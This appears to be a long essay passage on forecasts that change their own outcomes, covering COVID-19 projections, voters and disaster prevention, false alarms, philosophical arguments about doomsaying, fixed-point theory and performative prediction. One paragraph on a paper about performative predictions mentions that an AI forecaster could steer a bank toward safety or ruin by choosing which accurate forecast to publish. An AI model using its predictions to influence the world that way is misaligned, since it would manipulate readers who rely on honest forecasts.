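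Sweden is the usual comparison because it did not order people to stay at home in the spring of 2020. It banned large gatherings, moved teaching for older students online and otherwise relied mostly on advice. Scaled to Sweden's population, Report 9's worst case would have meant about 80,000 deaths. By the end of June, about 5,400 people there had died of COVID-19.

This comparison does not test the worst case, because Swedes changed their behaviour a great deal. A projection from April 2020 is a closer test. Researchers at Uppsala University and elsewhere adapted Imperial's approach to Sweden and projected more than 80,000 deaths by July under the policies Sweden already had. Sweden largely kept those policies, so the forecast's condition roughly held. The forecast was still badly wrong, most likely because the researchers underestimated how much people would change their behaviour voluntarily.

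Critics of lockdowns cite this failure, while defenders point out that Sweden's first wave killed about ten times as many people per head as Norway's. The comparison also depends on the period, since Sweden's excess mortality (deaths above the number normally expected) was among the lowest in Europe over 2020 to 2022 as a whole.

Estimates of deaths averted have the same problem. In *Nature* in June 2020, Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial estimated that government measures had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in eleven European countries by early May. Their model allowed transmission to change only when a government introduced a measure, so it counted the effects of voluntary caution as effects of policy. Kristian Soltesz and colleagues replied that the data were insufficient to separate the effects of the different measures. Sweden had no lockdown, and the model assigned the ban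 on public events there much of the effect that it assigned to lockdowns elsewhere.

At the other extreme, the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke concluded in a 2022 review that lockdowns in the spring of 2020 reduced deaths by only 0.2%. Many epidemiologists objected to how they had chosen and weighted the studies. The two estimates also measure different effects, because Flaxman's team compared reality with a world in which nobody reacted, while the economists estimated what compulsory measures added to voluntary ones. The response as a whole clearly saved many lives, but researchers still disagree about how many of them depended on legal orders.

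### Grading the scenario nearest to what happened

Conditional forecasts are easier to check if modellers publish several, each with a different condition, and later grade the one whose condition came closest to what happened. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub made this possible on a large scale. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it released 14 rounds of projections, nearly all with four scenarios. The four might pair high or low vaccination with a more or less infectious variant. Between four and nine teams modelled the same scenarios, and the Hub combined their results.

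*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) excluded the weeks after an unexpected variant had become dominant. For the remaining weeks, it graded only the scenarios closest to the real vaccination rates and variants, which left 31% of the original material. An unexpected variant overturned the assumptions in half of the rounds, after 22 weeks on average.

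The combined projections gave ranges that were meant to contain the true number 95% of the time but did so about 79% of the time, compared with only about 40% for single models. The combined projections also did much better than assuming that cases would stay at their current level. But they identified only 24% of the periods in which cases, hospital admissions or deaths were rising, when a warning is most useful.

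This method is fairer than comparing every scenario with reality, but it is also lenient. A hospital that had planned around a scenario for six months gained little from learning later that the forecast's error was excused because a new variant had appeared. The team also lacked the data to judge scenarios about restrictions such as distancing, so it could not apply the method to the kind of response that makes an epidemic forecast self-defeating.

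Judging a model only by the scenario closest to actual conditions can still be misleading. Suppose a model projects 1,000 hospital admissions if half the population is vaccinated, but only 40% get vaccinated and there are 1,000 admissions. The projection looks perfect, but if 50% vaccination would have led to only 800 admissions, the model was too pessimistic. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, tested this method on simulated epidemics in 50 places, where they knew what would have happened under every scenario. The method gave systematically biased results. They recommend other methods, such as rerunning the model with the conditions that actually occurred.

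Sweden's public health agency has evaluated its own COVID-19 scenarios. In *Comparison between simulated scenarios and Swedish COVID-19 cases throughout the pandemic*, Darabi, Galanis and colleagues (2025) found that 9 of 27 scenarios resembled the real curve of infections, and that 7 of 11 rounds contained at least one that did. The success rate is higher by round because a round with three scenarios has three chances to produce a match. The team set its threshold for resemblance partly by judging by eye which curves matched.

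A projection can be wrong even if nobody responds to it. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the agency's two COVID-19 scenarios predicted the date of the winter peak to within about a week but overestimated its size. The agency's suggested reasons include immunity from a large summer wave, milder disease and less testing, and none involves people reacting to the outlook.

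Newer methods update the choice of scenario during the season. In *Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support*, Fiandrino, Paolotti and colleagues (2026) used incoming hospital data to select individual simulated curves from the US influenza projections. In tests on two past winters, the method identified the most likely scenarios early and improved accuracy.

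### Forecasting only a few weeks ahead

Forecasters can also limit self-defeat by predicting only a short period ahead, which leaves people little time to change the outcome. According to Report 9, new restrictions take two to three weeks to affect hospital admissions, because people already infected continue to fall ill. Next week's admissions therefore depend mostly on infections that have already happened.

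Most regular forecasting programmes work this way. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports that the CDC's FluSight programme asked teams for forecasts one, two and three weeks ahead in the 2024–25 season. Europe's RespiCast programme looks one to four weeks ahead, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026). Because these forecasts are unconditional, evaluators can compare them directly with what happened. In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) compared ten seasons of forecasts with outcomes and found that FluSight's combined forecast was among the best every year.

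Short forecasts are also usually more accurate. In the Scenario Hub evaluation, the error of the long projections was 1.4 to 2 times that of four-week forecasts, which benefited from newer data. Even six weeks can be too long when behaviour is changing quickly. In *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014) made weekly forecasts up to six weeks ahead, and those that assumed no further change in control measures were too high for Liberia.

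However, a short-term forecast often comes too late to prevent anything. It can help a hospital decide how many nurses it needs next week, but in one of the CDC's Ebola scenarios, getting 70% of patients into treatment units took 90 days. Governments had to start that work based on a longer-term, conditional forecast.

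## How people judge warnings after a disaster is prevented

A government that acts on a long-range warning may later have to defend the expense to people who saw nothing go wrong. The disputes over Y2K and COVID-19 include many apparent examples of the preparedness paradox, in which people mistake a prevented disaster for a false alarm. These examples cannot show how common the mistake is or whether successful prevention causes it.

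Researchers could test this directly by describing the same flood risk to two groups, then telling one that a levee had held back the water and the other that the flood had wrecked the town. The first group would be making the mistake if they rated the original danger lower than the second group did, even though they knew that only the levee had saved the town. The best-known research is less direct. It examines whether voters reward prevention, how people behave after a lucky escape, and whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings.

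Only the research on voters concerns prevention itself. The other evidence is about lucky escapes, in which the danger was real but chance removed it, and false alarms, in which the forecast was wrong. That evidence is still relevant because a resident who comes home to a dry house often cannot tell whether engineers prevented a flood, luck did, or the forecast was wrong.

### Whether voters reward prevention

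Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They followed each county over time so that lasting differences between counties would not distort the result. When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, brought no measurable gain. Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run.

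"Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" suggests that voters may not reward preparedness spending because they cannot observe how bad a disaster would have been without it. This explanation is close to the preparedness paradox, but the paper did not test it directly, and another of its results suggests a simpler one. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, but not relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, even though its benefits are easy to see. Almost all preparedness spending also went to communities, so voters may just have preferred money paid to them personally.

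In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised disaster spending by increasing taxes and cutting other programmes. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

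People may not vote the way they answer surveys, so the team also looked at state referendums on disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine out of eleven, or 82%, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. Eleven votes are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular, and some took place soon after a disaster. But the results don't suggest that voters dislike paying for prevention.

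The two studies are compatible if voters value prevention but seldom hear about it. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while a drain that handles heavy rain gets no coverage. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research that also attributes opposition to poor information about the benefits rather than to a lack of personal experience with disasters. Politicians may add to the problem. Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention, which gives them little reason to publicize prevention.

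Healy and Malhotra found tentative evidence that publicity helps a governing party get credit for preparedness. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities preparedness grants and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere, although other differences between the counties could explain this.

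Attention to a danger can also fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but hardly enough to explain such a large drop.

This research found that prevention often goes unrewarded, but none of it measured how dangerous people thought a prevented disaster had been. Voters might fail to reward a new levee because they never noticed it, not because they concluded it was unnecessary. The lack of reward would discourage politicians even if nobody ever drew that mistaken conclusion, which defines the preparedness paradox.

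### Lucky escapes

A *near miss* is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not, such as a hurricane that turns away from a city at the last moment. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that participants who had information about an earlier near miss were less likely to say they would buy flood insurance. Specialists in risk and natural disasters reacted the same way as the general public. In a second study, near misses also made participants less cautious when deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, even though the researchers told them the probability of damage.

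Dillon explains in *Close encounters* that people become less cautious if they see a near miss as a disaster they avoided, but more cautious if they see it as one that almost happened. A homeowner might feel safe because a mudslide stopped short of the house, or frightened because only a few trees stopped it. In a later experiment, described in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that a near miss with no visible damage made people more optimistic in general, and that this optimism helped explain why they took fewer precautions.

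Real evacuations give weaker support. In 1996 many people in South Carolina left home before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the coast later that summer. Dillon recounts that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the unnecessary trip for Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to leave for Fran.

People who escape by luck have no reason to feel safer next time, but people whose levee held do, because the levee will still be there. They are mistaken only if they decide that the river was never dangerous and stop maintaining the levee. The near-miss experiments therefore do not measure the preparedness paradox, but they make it more believable by showing that a harmless outcome can reassure people who have accurate information about the risk.

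### False alarms and the "cry wolf" effect

A tornado warning counts as a false alarm if no tornado appears in the area it covers. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average), expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. This suggests that people had stopped taking warnings seriously, but the study used casualty figures and did not observe who took shelter.

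Surveys disagree on whether false alarms affect how people respond to warnings. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that in the southeastern United States, a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents took shelter. Residents had little idea what the rate was and overestimated the accuracy of warnings. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Other researchers have found that actual rates do affect behaviour.

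Laboratory experiments can control the false-alarm rate exactly. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if they did nothing and the temperature fell below freezing. A computer gave them advice, which was sometimes a false alarm. Participants made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low. Reducing the rate slightly did not significantly change how often they followed the advice.

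In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) measured how much people would pay for warnings of differing accuracy. Participants paid less for less accurate warnings, but not by as much as the errors justified. When the bad event was unlikely, they did not fully allow for the cost of false alarms.

People seem to tolerate a fair number of false alarms, but not an unlimited one. In Carnation, Washington, an upstream dam's alarm went off falsely so often that residents stopped evacuating. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up".

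Forecasters can reduce false alarms, but they may miss more real threats as a result. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes how American forecasters began to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning. They then missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover.

The cry-wolf research is about wrong forecasts, but it may also apply to forecasts that prevented a disaster. If people mistake the success for a false alarm, the forecaster loses as much trust as if the danger had never existed. An article from AIHA, an association of workplace safety specialists, makes this point about near misses, which look like false alarms to most people until something bad happens.

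### Why a forecaster might claim certainty

Forecasters have several reasons to overstate a danger. People get more blame for failing to prepare for a disaster than for taking unnecessary precautions, as Quiggin argued about managers before 2000. A forecaster may also worry that an accurate warning will fail because everyone who hears it will expect somebody else to act.

The agronomist from the earlier example thinks that famine is 90% likely without relief and 10% likely with it. Suppose that one country's grain would be enough, and that each possible donor thinks there is an 80% chance that another will send it. A donor's own grain matters only in the remaining 20% of cases, so sending it reduces the risk of famine by

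0.20 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.16

or 16 percentage points. If the donor were sure that nobody else would help, the reduction would be 80 points, five times as much. But if every donor waits for the others, no grain arrives. The agronomist may therefore be tempted to announce that there will be a famine, so that each donor stops counting on the rest.

This works only if donors take her to mean that nobody else will help. If they take her to mean that help is useless, as Ehrlich's prologue implied, they have no reason to send grain.

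There is a little evidence that people assume others have dealt with a problem. Kellogg Insight, a magazine about research at Northwestern University's business school, describes an experiment in which 200 people read about a family with chemicals in its drinking water. Participants who learned that the chemicals were common in tap water were more likely to think the family would stay healthy and that the government had made sure the water was safe. If this happens with larger dangers, stressing how widespread a problem is could make people less worried.

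Some forecasters may overstate a danger unintentionally because they underestimate how much other people will do to prevent it. Stefan Schubert calls this error sleepwalk bias.

### Jonas and the duty to fear

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), the philosopher Hans Jonas gave a moral reason for taking the worst forecasts seriously. He argued that technology can now affect people in the distant future but our ability to predict its effects has not kept up, so we have a duty to imagine the harm it might do and to let ourselves be afraid. He called this the "heuristics of fear", because people often discover what they value only when they see it threatened.

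Jonas concluded that decision-makers should give more weight to a prophecy of doom than to a prophecy of bliss. When deciding whether to go ahead with a project that might destroy humanity, they should treat even a doubtful possibility of that outcome as certain. He argued that nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of future generations, though a person may gamble with their own life. He also argued that humanity can manage without a risky project's benefits, however great, but could not recover from extinction.

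He also defended prophets whose predictions fail. He argued that they speak to prevent the disaster, so it would be very unjust to mock them when things turn out better. "To have been wrong," he wrote, "may be their merit." A prophet deserves this credit only if the danger was real and the warning helped to avert it.

Jonas's rule is about how to make decisions, and people can follow it without exaggerating. An engineer can design a bridge to withstand a storm while saying openly that she thinks the storm is very unlikely. But Jonas also considered whether governments might one day need something like Plato's "noble lie" to make people accept sacrifices, and he called this a dangerous game.

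His rule of giving priority to the worst forecast is also hard to apply when every option could end in disaster. In the debate over food aid to India, for example, people could predict famine whether the aid continued or stopped, and the rule gives no way to choose between those forecasts.

### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy built on Jonas in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), whose central idea is known in English as "enlightened doomsaying". He thinks the main obstacle to prevention is disbelief, since people often know about a danger without believing it will happen. He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before 1914 a war with Germany seemed to him both probable and impossible.

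Dupuy blames this on how people normally think about time. They picture the future as a set of branches, where a disaster is only one possibility and disappears if they prevent it. He proposes that they instead imagine the disaster as a fixed part of the future and decide what to do from that point of view.

He illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of warning people who ignore him, so he dresses in mourning. When a crowd asks who has died, he replies that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help build the ark, so that Noah's words will become false.

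If people prevent a disaster, it cannot have been truly fixed. Dupuy answers this difficulty with the example of nuclear deterrence. He argues that leaders avoided nuclear war because it seemed like a fate that an accident could bring about at any time. He concludes that the image of the future should be frightening and believable enough to make people prevent the disaster, barring an accident. Because an accident is always possible, the disaster remains part of the future even while prevention is working.

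Dupuy wants people to act as if the disaster were their destiny while knowing that they are free to avoid it, so he is not simply recommending exaggeration. But this idea may not frighten people who know it is a way of thinking, and it misleads those who take it literally. His approach also doesn't require a date for the disaster, so a century without a disaster would not count against the prediction.

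People probably do not need to believe a disaster is certain before they will act. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol while the science was still unsettled. However, replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and uncertainty might still prevent action when the alternatives are more expensive.

### The cost in honesty and trust

People need accurate probabilities to choose between dangers. Suppose ten experts each warn a minister about a different danger, and only two would lead to disaster if she did nothing. If all ten say that disaster is certain, she can't tell which two to deal with. She can only give each a 20% chance and may reasonably ignore them all, so exaggerating helps an expert only if most of the others are honest.

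The effect on later trust is less clear. Research on false alarms suggests that an occasional mistake does limited damage, which weakens the claim that one exaggerated warning will make people ignore the next. But a weather service issues warnings constantly, and the public sees that some are right. Somebody who forecasts a global famine may have only one chance, and people still remembered Ehrlich for his failed forecast when he died 58 years later. His case also shows that forecasters who claimed certainty cannot defend their forecasts when prevention works.

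Admitting uncertainty may not make a warning less effective. When LeClerc and Joslyn added a probability to the forecasts in their road-salting experiment, participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions. But each participant decided alone, so the experiment did not test whether probabilities help when everyone is waiting for somebody else to act.

The agronomist can deal with that problem honestly by telling donors what the others are doing. She could say that famine is 90% likely without relief and that no country has sent grain yet. Donors would then have no reason to assume help was on its way. Once some ships have sailed, she has to report that too. The remaining donors may then decide they are not needed, so she should also say how much grain is still missing.

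## When a public forecast can be accurate

Suppose an epidemiologist has to publish the probability that an outbreak will overwhelm the hospitals. She thinks it is 80% if nobody responds. But people who read her forecast will take precautions, so 80% becomes too high once she publishes it. If she lowers the figure to allow for this, people take fewer precautions and the new figure may be too low. It can seem that any figure she publishes will be wrong.

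According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason. In 1954, two papers showed that an accurate forecast often exists. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote one about economic forecasts, and Herbert Simon wrote the other about election polls.

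### The answer of 1954

The forecaster can treat people's reaction as part of what she is forecasting. Suppose that when she publishes the probability f, people respond in proportion to it, and the risk becomes

risk = 0.8 − 0.7f

| Published forecast | Risk after people respond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 24% | 63% |
| 47% | 47% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 100% | 10% |

She needs a fixed point, a forecast that equals the risk it leads to, so f = 0.8 − 0.7f. This gives 1.7f = 0.8, or f ≈ 0.47. If she publishes 47%, people take just enough precautions to bring the risk down from 80% to 47%.

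The same reasoning works for any reaction without sudden jumps. The actual risk cannot be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%. As her forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the risk therefore starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it, so the two must be equal at some point. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of many quantities at once.

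The philosopher Roger Buck thought the argument depended on a series of corrections that settle down. They do settle in the example, where successive forecasts of 80%, 24%, 63%, 36% and 55% get closer to 47%. But Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that Buck had misunderstood their theorem. A fixed point can exist even if the corrections never settle. If the risk were 1 − f, a forecast of 80% would be corrected to 20%, then back to 80%, and so on forever, yet a forecast of 50% would be accurate. A forecaster who knows how people will react can calculate the accurate forecast and publish it straight away.

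*Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) quotes Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that an accurate public forecast is possible if an accurate private one is. A private forecast is one that the people concerned never hear. Grunberg and Modigliani did not address whether accurate private forecasts are possible, though they thought the main difficulties lay there.

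### When no number is accurate

Now suppose that only the government can reduce the risk, and that it acts only if the published forecast is above 50%. If the epidemiologist publishes 50% or less, the government does nothing and the risk stays at 80%. If she publishes anything higher, the government acts and the risk falls to 10%. Every number she could publish is wrong, even though she knows exactly how the government will react.

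The theorem does not apply here because the risk jumps from 80% to 10% without passing through the values in between. Such rules are common. Perdomo cites school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed cutoff.

In a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, John Barrow of the University of Sussex objected that Brouwer's theorem cannot be applied to choices, because a choice is one thing or another. This is a good objection when the forecast only names a winner, or when one decision-maker follows a strict rule. It is weaker when the forecast is a probability or a vote share and millions of people are choosing. Each person may switch at a cutoff, but if the cutoffs differ, the total response changes almost smoothly with the forecast.

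Uncertainty can have the same effect. Suppose the epidemiologist knows only that the government's cutoff is somewhere between 40% and 60%, with every value equally likely. The higher her forecast within that range, the more likely the government is to act. A forecast of about 49% gives a 44% chance of action, so the risk is 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.44, which is also about 49%. This forecast accurately reflects what she knows, although someone who knew the cutoff could say whether the risk would be 80% or 10%.

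Some people react to a forecast by trying to make it wrong. A commenter on the blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* mentions a friend who tries to thwart a forecast of their half-marathon time. The commenter thinks such cases are very different from, say, forecasts of how much the climate will warm.

Economists have disagreed about how often an accurate public forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that one may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. But Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version. For disaster warnings, an accurate number is more likely to exist when many households each decide for themselves than when one ministry acts only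 when a fixed threshold is reached.

### What a fixed point does not settle

A situation can have several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Given the reaction assumed in the paper, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. The newspaper can therefore publish an accurate forecast that leaves the bank fairly safe or one that probably ruins it. Oesterheld and colleagues would want a highly capable AI forecaster to choose the good fixed point, or ideally not to think about influencing the world at all.

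This happens because a forecast of a bank run is partly self-fulfilling. If a higher forecast always lowers the risk, at most one public forecast can be accurate. But a disaster warning might prompt action when the forecast risk is moderate and despair when it is very high. If donors send grain when famine seems likely but give up when it seems certain, as the Paddocks wanted America to do with India, more than one public forecast may be accurate.

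An accurate forecast may also do less good than an inaccurate one. In the example with the gradual response, publishing 47% leaves a 47% risk, while publishing 100% would reduce the risk to 10%. The exaggerated forecast protects people better as long as they keep believing it, but the extra safety may not be worthwhile if the precautions are burdensome. The calculation used to find the accurate forecast does not include these benefits and burdens.

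The greatest practical difficulty is that the forecaster has to know in advance how people will react. Suppose they respond only half as strongly as the epidemiologist expects, so that the risk is really 0.8 − 0.35f. Her forecast of 47% then leads to a risk of 64%, whereas a forecast of 59% would have been accurate. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the accurate forecast changes with how much people believe the forecaster. An accurate forecast may therefore exist even if no one can find it. In September 2014, for example, the CDC would have needed to know how much its projection would change funerals and treatment in Liberia.

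Repeated experience of the same situation can help make a public forecast accurate. In Palacio-Vera's model, people change their expectations after each mistaken forecast. If enough of them do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy, an accurate public forecast is possible even if the forecaster does not know how much people believe it. A country facing an unfamiliar epidemic has little of the past experience that drivers get from daily traffic.

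### Forecasts conditional on the response

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will respond can publish a conditional forecast for each possible response, which was the blog post's main recommendation. Its author thinks this would help climate scientists, who are reluctant to publish forecasts that account for society's response because reassuring numbers might weaken the concern that drives that response.

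In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) worked out when this solves the problem. Their example is a simplified forecast of COVID-19 cases. Policymakers introduce social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half. Distancing always leads to few cases, and no distancing always leads to many.

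No unconditional forecast can be right. Policymakers respond to a high probability of many cases by introducing distancing, which prevents the cases, and if the probability is low they do nothing and the virus spreads. But a forecaster can say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. Policymakers then choose distancing, and there are few cases. Both statements are correct, although nobody observes what would have happened without distancing.

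The same approach works for the government that acts only above 50%. The epidemiologist can say that the risk is 80% if the government does nothing and 10% if it acts, which is true whatever the government does. These two figures are also more useful for the government's decision than a single probability, because they show that acting would reduce the risk by 70 percentage points.

Boeken and colleagues prove that an accurate conditional forecast exists if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the response it names. In that case, the probability of the outcome given that response does not depend on what the forecaster says. If the forecast can also affect the outcome in other ways, an accurate conditional forecast is not guaranteed to exist. The proof constructs a case in which people react in a way the forecast does not name and make every possible conditional forecast wrong,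 much as the government's 50% rule makes every unconditional forecast wrong.

Epidemic forecasts can easily fail this test. Suppose the epidemiologist forecasts the risk "if the government does not order distancing". Frightened people may stay home without an order, so her forecast affects the outcome through behaviour her condition does not cover. If this voluntary caution makes the risk without an order 0.8 − 0.7f, where f is now her conditional forecast, the only accurate figure is again 47%. She can find this fixed point only if she knows how people will react, which the conditional forecast was supposed to make unnecessary. The Uppsala projection for Sweden had a condition of this kind, since it specified the government's policies but not voluntary behaviour, which had to be estimated.

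The theorem also requires that nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. Suppose half of all outbreaks are mild and half are severe, and officials privately know which kind they face. With distancing, a mild outbreak never overwhelms the hospitals and a severe one does 40% of the time. After an alarming forecast, officials order distancing in every outbreak, so the risk of overwhelmed hospitals when they act is 20%. After a reassuring forecast, they order it only in severe outbreaks, so the risk when they act is 40%. The forecast changes which outbreaks get distancing, so it also changes the correct estimate of the risk when officials act.

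The remedy in both cases is to specify the condition more fully. The epidemiologist could give separate figures for mild and severe outbreaks, or forecast the risk at a stated level of contact between people, whether or not the government ordered it. Imperial College's figure of 510,000 deaths had a very broad condition, that nobody would change their behaviour at all, but such a condition may describe a situation that will never occur. A forecast conditional on people's behaviour can also be less useful to a minister, who can close schools but cannot directly choose how often people meet.

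Some subjects fit the theorem better. Boeken and colleagues mention forecasts of global temperature under different emissions scenarios. People respond to these forecasts mainly by changing emissions, which each scenario already specifies. The 1979 estimate of ozone loss at a given level of chlorine was similar, since people could do little about the ozone layer except limit the chemicals that destroy it. Still, Boeken and colleagues admit that their requirement may be hard to justify in practice.

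Conditional forecasts also don't meet everyone's needs. A hospital manager deciding how many beds to prepare needs an unconditional forecast, and anyone who provides one again faces the problem that people may respond to the forecast in ways that make it wrong.

### Later work on performative prediction

Since 2020, much of the research on this problem has come from machine learning. That year Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. The problem arises whenever an organisation acts on a model's predictions. If a school uses a model to decide which students to help, the help changes who graduates, and the next version of the model is trained on those changed results. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) observes that accuracy can be "a paradoxical notion" in such cases.

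Researchers in this field call a model *performatively stable* if it is still the best model for the data that result from using it. Such a model is the counterpart of a fixed point. Early methods for finding stable models required outcomes to change smoothly with the predictions, so they did not cover rules with a cutoff.

Perdomo removed this assumption by letting the forecaster choose between forecasts at random. For the government that acts only above 50%, she could publish 50% four times out of seven and 50.1% three times out of seven. The government would act only after the higher number, so the average risk would be

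4/7 × 80% + 3/7 × 10% = 50%

This almost exactly matches her average forecast. Perdomo proved that a forecaster who learns from repeated trials can find a random mixture of forecasts that is accurate in this sense, however people react. But the forecasts are accurate only on average. Anyone who sees a forecast of 50.1% and knows the government's rule can tell that the real risk is 10%.

Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be nearly useless. Suppose an event's true probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster can be right on average by giving forecasts around 50%, from which people learn nothing about what will happen. A forecast of 0% would always be one point too low, but the event would then happen only 1% of the time. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports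 more generally that a perfectly accurate forecast can still score very badly.

A forecaster can also publish a set of possible values instead of one number. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proves that there is always a set that remains correct after people react to it. When the forecast does not influence the outcome, the set contains only the usual single estimate. However, a set may be too wide to guide a decision. A minister would learn little from being told that a risk is between 10% and 80%.

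*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies prediction sets that should contain the true outcome a chosen percentage of the time, even though outcomes react to the forecast. It measures the strength of that reaction by L. If L is below 1, meaning that outcomes shift by less than the forecast does, a forecaster can find useful sets by repeatedly updating the model. The data required grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so an L of 0.9 requires about 25 times as much data as an L of 0.5. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee sets that are both reliable and informative.

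## How to score a warning that was acted on

A warner puts the chance of disaster at 80% if nobody acts and 5% if people do. A sceptic puts it at 5% either way. The government acts, and no disaster follows.

Statisticians often grade a probability with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Because the government acted, we grade both people on their 5% forecast, and each scores (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025. Both scores are nearly perfect, even though at least one of the two people was badly wrong about the danger.

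| What happens | Warner's score | Sceptic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Government acts, no disaster | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Government acts, disaster | 0.9025 | 0.9025 |
| Nobody acts, no disaster | 0.64 | 0.0025 |
| Nobody acts, disaster | 0.04 | 0.9025 |

The warner and the sceptic get different scores only if nobody acts on the warning. If someone does act, another scoring rule would not separate them, because both gave the same probability for what happened. More cases of the same kind would not help either, since the two would have identical records even after governments had acted on a hundred such warnings. Evidence other than the final outcome is needed to tell which of them was right.

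### Grading the stated words, or voiding the forecast

The simplest remedy is to score the forecast as originally stated. If a forecaster gave an unconditional 80% chance of disaster and none occurred, the Brier score is 0.64. This is fair to Ehrlich and Yardeni, who made unconditional forecasts. The method requires a record of the original words, and it fails when the forecaster described the same forecast differently at different times.

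A warner can also give an honest unconditional forecast. One who thinks the government is 90% likely to act would say

0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.125

If no disaster follows, the warner's 12.5% forecast gets a Brier score of about 0.016, slightly worse than the sceptic's 0.0025, even if the warner was right about everything. The comparison becomes fairer over many warnings, because governments would sometimes fail to act and the warner would score much better than the sceptic in the disasters that followed, though all the useful information would still come from the cases in which nobody acted.

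Another remedy is to void any forecast whose condition was not met. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a market of this kind, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. Traders bet on what would follow from each possible action, and the organiser cancels every bet on an action that nobody took.

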